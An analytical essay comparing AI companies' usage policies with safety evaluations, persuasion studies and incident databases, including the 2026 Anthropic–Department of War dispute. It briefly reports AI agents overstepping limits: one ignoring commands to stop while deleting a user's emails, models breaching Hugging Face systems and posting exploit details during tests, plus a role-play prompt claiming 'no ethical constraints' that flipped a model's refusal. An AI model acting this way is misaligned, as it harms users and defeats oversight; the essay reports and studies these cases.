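China's national standard treats inciting people to overthrow the socialist system as a harm to prevent. A provider that follows it must prevent its model from writing a citizen an essay that calls for an end to one-party rule. Anthropic's policy allows that request, but forbids helping an official find such essays so that a ministry can delete them. Readers can therefore learn little from a model's score for "societal harm" unless they know whose list of harms the test prompts came from.

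Anthropic's published policy bans tracking people without consent, which would rule out much ordinary spying. The company can still permit governments to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence, which Amodei supports, because it writes separate restrictions into some government contracts.

OpenAI must approve any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use. Its principles for such partnerships rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, which it defines partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". Under that definition, surveillance that a legislature has authorised and limited might not count, however many people it covers. The definition also includes fabricating evidence and retaliating against people for using their rights. The principles also rule out using AI to bypass elections, audits or the lines of responsibility that keep officials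 accountable, whereas few of the rules for ordinary users protect institutions directly.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought publicly over these terms. The department already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions to the lawful uses it permitted: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Months of negotiation had ended in deadlock over these exceptions, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

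On 26 February, Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". He said it had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory because the department would be treating the company as a danger and Claude as essential.

The two exceptions had different grounds. Amodei argued that today's models are too unreliable to run weapons without human control, but left open that such weapons might one day be needed. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle, and held that where it is legal, this is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI, so a promise to obey the law can't resolve the objection.

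The day after Amodei's statement, Hegseth announced the designation and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* observed that the first two look the same as the demands that had caused Anthropic's deal to fail.

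OpenAI's published contract language is weaker than the red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already requires human control. Beyond that, OpenAI relies on keeping its models in the cloud, where it maintains its own safeguards, and off devices that could go into a weapon.

The original text on surveillance ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and said this included tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The amendment addresses much of Amodei's argument about purchased records, because it forbids tracking that the law may allow. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out data about Americans that analysts gather while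 looking for something else.

Outsiders can't tell how well these terms work. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had offered no proof that the limits would hold. OpenAI says it can check, because its classifiers run on the system and its security-cleared staff work alongside the department. But this means OpenAI judges whether its own customer is misusing the service it sells.

The Department of War confirmed Anthropic's designation in a letter of 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the company would challenge the decision in court. He also argued that the label applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department, which left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

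### How little of this the tests cover

Developers publish little about the social effects of their models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. They scored each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. A 0 meant no mention of the subject, a 1 a vague mention, and a 3 enough detail to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

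Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies subject by subject, and a paper devoted to bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was. Still, interviews with developers also suggest a gap. One told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or meet a legal requirement.

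For harm to society, the larger problem is that Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority. Their review covered only properties that a tester can examine in the model itself, and these effects depend on how people use a model. That limit was sensible for a study of developers' reports, but it means that even a review of "social impact" covers almost none of the damage discussed here.

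The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. It names four "systemic" risks from the most powerful models: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is closest to the election clauses because it covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

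Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well six well-known benchmarks cover the code. They had a language model sort all 194,955 questions by the abilities and tendencies that the code lists, after checking its sorting against experts' labels on a sample. By their count, 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but coverage looks weaker when that figure is broken down.

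| What the question tests | Questions counted towards manipulation |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Handling images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Conflict with human intentions | 813 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |

Only the last row tests manipulation directly, and it makes up 0.3% of all the questions. Most of the first row comes from a general knowledge exam. The researchers treat a wrong answer on it as a sign that the model makes things up, but an error such as a wrong date in a history question is not manipulation of a population.

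The audit shows how easily a developer could claim broad coverage of a societal risk with questions written for another purpose. It doesn't show that better tests are missing, because Prandi and colleagues chose mostly general benchmarks that large developers often cite and left out refusal datasets such as AIR-Bench, which has prompts on political persuasion.

### Judging manipulation

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public index around the same four risks, using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. They tested 18 models on reworded prompts and on longer invented scenarios. Seven of the nine developers got their worst scores on manipulation, but each risk has its own benchmarks, so the manipulation items may be harder.

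The scenario around a request can change whether a model refuses it. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, refused a plain request to build an AI that would spread propaganda against feminist movements. It agreed when the request came from a supposed strategist advising a government, with meeting notes attached and a system prompt that told the model it had no ethical constraints.

Human raters agreed well with one another on manipulation (a kappa of 0.79 on 50 responses), but one of the two model judges agreed with them less (0.66). A person checked 24 altered manipulation prompts against the originals and found that only 16 still tested the same harm, compared with 23 of 24 for loss of control. In one published example, the rewording model changed a request for "gender-based propaganda" into a narrower and more openly hateful request for misogynistic campaigns. Small changes of wording can turn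 manipulation into something else because it depends on who is speaking to whom and why.

### Persuasion experiments and elections

Researchers have come closer to measuring an outcome by having models try to persuade people. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

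The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. A month after one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The most persuasive method was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. But the most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to invent its facts produced no significant gain.

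*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. The next table shows how many points opinions changed.

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
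| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage therefore came from quantity, which supports OpenAI's decision to regulate scale and ban public campaign chatbots even when what they write is true.

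These experiments are much weaker evidence about who wins elections, because the participants were paid, heard one side, and rated policies instead of voting. Nature Asia (2025) gives a similar caution about separate experiments on voters, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 40% of that lasts until polling day. If 1% of the electorate has such a conversation, average opinion moves by 0.04 points. If 20% does, it moves by 0.8 points, which could matter in a close race unless the other side uses a chatbot too. The effect on an election thus depends heavily on how many people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes, which a paid survey can't measure.

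Opinion change may also be the wrong thing to measure. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking with a model. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The set-ups that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach came last of eight. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more from a chatbot that gets its own supporters to the polls than from one that argues with opponents. However, signing a petition is easier than voting, and the researchers did not measure turnout.

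## Harms the policies leave out

A harm can be missing from a company's safeguards in three ways. The usage policy may have no clause on it. The policy may have a clause but no evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule works. Or users may not be the ones who cause the harm, in which case a policy that binds only users can't prevent it.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation to fire a worker. No evaluation covers this rule, and a refusal dataset can't show whether the review took place, because it happens after the model has answered. Researchers do often measure wrongful refusal, but usage policies leave it out because users don't commit it.

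| Harm | Nearest clause in the four policies | What tests measure | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of work | Review of decisions about individual workers | Refusals of requests that would disempower workers | Employers and developers |
| Environmental cost | None | Nothing that a refusal rate could capture | Developers, and all users together |
| Loss of skill | Bans on academic dishonesty and plagiarism | Emotional reliance, but not skill | Users, to themselves |
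| Unintended harm by agents | Users must answer for their agents | False reports, hazardous robot actions | Nobody deliberately |
| Wrongful refusal | None | Over-refusal rate | Developers |

### Loss of work

In 2024, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that no company's policy covered "disempowering workers". The category came from an executive order of October 2023, in which the White House warned against AI that weakens workers' rights, worsens jobs, encourages undue surveillance or disrupts the labour force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AIR-Bench has at least 15 prompts on each of those four risks, even though no company had a rule about them.

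Current policies cover some employment harms. Anthropic's review requirement applies to hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal, and changes to someone's shifts, hours or pay. OpenAI and SpaceXSI include employment among the areas where they restrict automated decisions. But these rules cover decisions that affect particular people, and Anthropic exempts "business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual".

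If a company asks Claude to choose 50 of its 500 clerks for dismissal, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the choices and the company to tell the clerks it used AI. If the company instead asks Claude to plan the closure of the whole department, and then replaces all 500 clerks with software, the exemption seems to apply and Anthropic requires neither step.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two allegations that differ in the same way, both from the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms. One is that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs disproportionately affected employees on protected leave. The other is that Montefiore Hospital used AI software to replace nurses who reviewed the use of care, despite safeguards in their contract. A rule like Anthropic's would cover Meta's choice of whom to lay off, but probably not the hospital's decision to replace the nurses.

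A policy could reasonably leave displacement out, since almost every useful program saves somebody some work and a ban on replacing labour would forbid bookkeeping software. On Feinberg's definition, the 500 clerks may not even have suffered a harm, since their setback resembles that of the shopkeeper whose rival sells something better. They have suffered one on Raz's definition, which requires only that their prospects have shrunk. A policy could require something milder than a ban, such as consulting workers before automating their jobs, but none of the four policies does.

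### Electricity and skill

Suppose a prompt uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, and a billion people send ten prompts a day:

0.3 Wh × 10 × 1,000,000,000 = 3 GWh a day

That is a constant demand of 125 megawatts, although each person uses only as much electricity as a 9-watt bulb does in 20 minutes. No sensible rule for users could forbid such a small amount. The developer can do far more about the total, because it chooses the size of the model and often where the electricity comes from.

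None of the four policies has a clause on pollution. If a factory owner asked an AI model how to dump solvents in a river unnoticed, the companies would have to rely mainly on their general bans on illegal activity. Anthropic's policy mentions the environment only in its weapons rules, which forbid making biological or chemical agents persist longer in it.

Loss of skill is also gradual, but the person harmed is the user. The closest rules are OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty and Anthropic's ban on plagiarism, which concern honesty rather than learning. If a teacher allows AI, a student can hand in generated essays for three years and never learn to write one, without breaking either rule.

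Lost skill could also weaken the companies' other safeguards. Anthropic defines a qualified reviewer as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the product's output. If a law firm's junior lawyers use the product so heavily that they never draft a brief themselves, the firm may have fewer qualified reviewers in ten years.

### Agents that nobody told to do harm

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. This kind of failure doesn't clearly break any clause in a usage policy. OpenAI bans destroying "another's system or property", but a user whose agent deletes the user's own emails hasn't damaged anyone else's property.

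Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with its policy. If an agent breaks into a server to finish a report, its user has broken the rule on hacking, regardless of what the user intended, so businesses have a reason to supervise their agents. Making users responsible works less well when an agent causes a kind of damage that no clause mentions. SpaceXSI bans "unauthorized actions on behalf of others", which could cover an agent that exceeds its instructions, although the wording seems to be aimed at people who act for someone without permission.

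OpenAI's human review requirement is more preventive because a person has to look at a high-stakes action before the agent takes it. This gap has narrowed since 2024, when only 6 of the 13 sets of policies in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* explicitly discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

A usage policy can't help when the developer itself is running the agent, because there is no customer to warn or ban. Atherton lists a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models reportedly compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In another, from April, Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of an exploit on public websites while Anthropic was testing it.

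### Harm from refusing

None of the four companies promises to answer users' questions. Anthropic accepts applications for adjusted safeguards and OpenAI accepts appeals, but neither process helps a parent who asks at midnight how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler and gets a refusal.

An over-refusal rate counts a refusal that harms the user the same as a refusal to write a rude limerick. Wu and colleagues' study of medical advice came closer to measuring that harm, but its method needs experts who largely agree on the right answer, so it would be harder to apply to questions about a divorce or a dispute with a landlord.

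### Animals and AI systems as victims

Two of the four companies explicitly protect animals. SpaceXSI bans "engaging in animal cruelty". Anthropic bans facilitating violence against animals and promoting, trivialising or glorifying cruelty to them. OpenAI and Google don't mention animals, though their bans on illegal activity would cover cruelty that breaks the law.

Under the sorting rule, SpaceXSI's clause counts as physical injury because it names the act of cruelty, while Anthropic's clause on glorifying cruelty counts as offence. It is unclear whether either company would object to a farmer who wants help fitting more hens into a shed, because the practice may be legal and ordinary and neither company defines cruelty.

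Anthropic is the only one of the four with a rule to protect AI systems. The rule covers only the company's own models, and only abuse that is both "sustained" and "needless", which seems to allow researchers to test a model with hostile prompts. It is easier to enforce than most rules because the abuse happens entirely in the conversation, where the company can see it. A company that sees a user write a phishing email, for example, may never learn whether anyone received it.

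### What the incident records show

Incident records can also show gaps in the policies. Atherton sorted the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. For each theme, the last column gives the nearest subject in the four usage policies.

| Theme | New entries | Nearest subject in the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Deception |
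| Political influence | 25 | Deception and societal harm |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | Partly deception, partly over-reliance |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | Conditions on equipment |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 | Rights violations |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | Rights violations and deception |
| Chatbots, self-harm and violence | 11 | Physical injury and distress |
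| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Computer security |
| Public power and automated decisions | 8 | Rights violations |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Automated decisions, or nothing |

Scams and political influence make up 35% of the incident entries, while deception accounts for 18% of the 175 policy clauses. Eight clauses cover offence, but the incidents have no separate theme for it.

The largest theme without a good match is errors in formal records. Many of these entries concern lawyers who filed briefs with citations that an AI had invented. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and Britain's Crown Prosecution Service are both on the list. Most of these lawyers probably didn't intend to deceive a court. They relied on a model without checking its output, although they were the kind of qualified reviewers that Anthropic's rules depend on.

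Most refusal datasets consist of text, so they may also miss harms from other media. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that classifies the database's entries.

### Why the counts can mislead

Atherton warns against using the number of entries under each theme to judge how often that harm occurs. For example, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and searched the local press for earlier ones. Without those 14 entries, political influence would fall from second place to a tie for sixth.

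The bias goes beyond one editor's choices. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

Suppose a million uses lead to 100 scams and 10,000 harmful refusals. If journalists report ten of the scams and one of the refusals, a database built from their reports gains ten entries for scams and one for refusals, although the refusals were a hundred times as common.

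Entries also vary in how many instances they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025. Some described individuals and others described whole groups of users, so they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

News-based records favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone can report. Environmental harm can go unrecorded for the same reason. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, an older set of ratings, only one incident had done more than negligible direct damage to the environment. These ratings barely cover electricity use, because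 a data centre that runs normally isn't an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that rating incidents one by one misses harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement.

Agent incidents are probably also undercounted. The database added 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity in three months. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Even for the failures they include, three leading incident collections don't explicitly record the mechanism by which the agent failed, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

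Consulting experts isn't an easy way to correct these omissions. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared security practitioners' ranking of risks with one based on 6,639 incidents, and the two agreed only weakly (a kappa of about 0.20, with an interval that includes zero). All but 342 of the incidents came from databases of software flaws, so they show little about wider harms.

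The incident counts are therefore better evidence that a harm exists than that it is rare. Nineteen entries on faulty records are good evidence that over-reliance causes problems, but the fact that only five entries cover jobs, prices and profiling is very weak evidence that AI does little economic harm.

### Do other documents cover the rest?

The main defence of these gaps is that a usage policy can bind only users, and that companies deal with everything else in other documents. This defence is sound for wrongful refusal, because users don't decide when a model refuses. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should refuse only when its rules require it, and when acting as an agent it should stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects. A model behaviour policy therefore covers both wrongful refusal and harm done by agents, although a user who suffers either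 can't enforce the policy against the company.

Catastrophic-risk frameworks cover the most dangerous things an agent might do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks cybersecurity, so it applies to a model that could break into other companies' systems during a test. But the April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm from an agent deleting one person's emails falls far below that threshold. The framework also tracks a risk only if the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, among other conditions. Mass unemployment could easily do enough economic damage to count as severe, but it would probably happen too gradually to count as instantaneous, and governments could do something to remedy it.

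The defence that usage policies only govern users is weakest for job losses, because an employer who replaces staff with a model is a user. Companies can also write rules for users about harms that build up over many uses. OpenAI already restricts honest campaign messages because of what large numbers of them might do to society. Companies are therefore choosing to leave workers out, which fits their commercial interests, since many businesses buy these models to save labour.

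The risks companies disclose in filings to investors leave much the same gap. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to American securities filings made before and after them in *Whose Risks Count?*. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

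In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Filings by Google's parent company covered the type of risk in the first case but not the second. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that when a harm falls on everyone, no single victim can hold the company to account, so the harm never becomes a financial risk that investors need to know about.

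The usage policies, the Model Spec and the Preparedness Framework have no rule on lost work, environmental damage or the gradual loss of skill. Technical standards could cover some of these harms, because they bind developers rather than users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) contains draft text for such standards that defines harm to include damage to the environment. US law already requires most large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whether or not AI is the reason. Responsibility for lost skill is the hardest to assign, because the people affected usually chose to use the model and may not notice the loss until they have to work without it.
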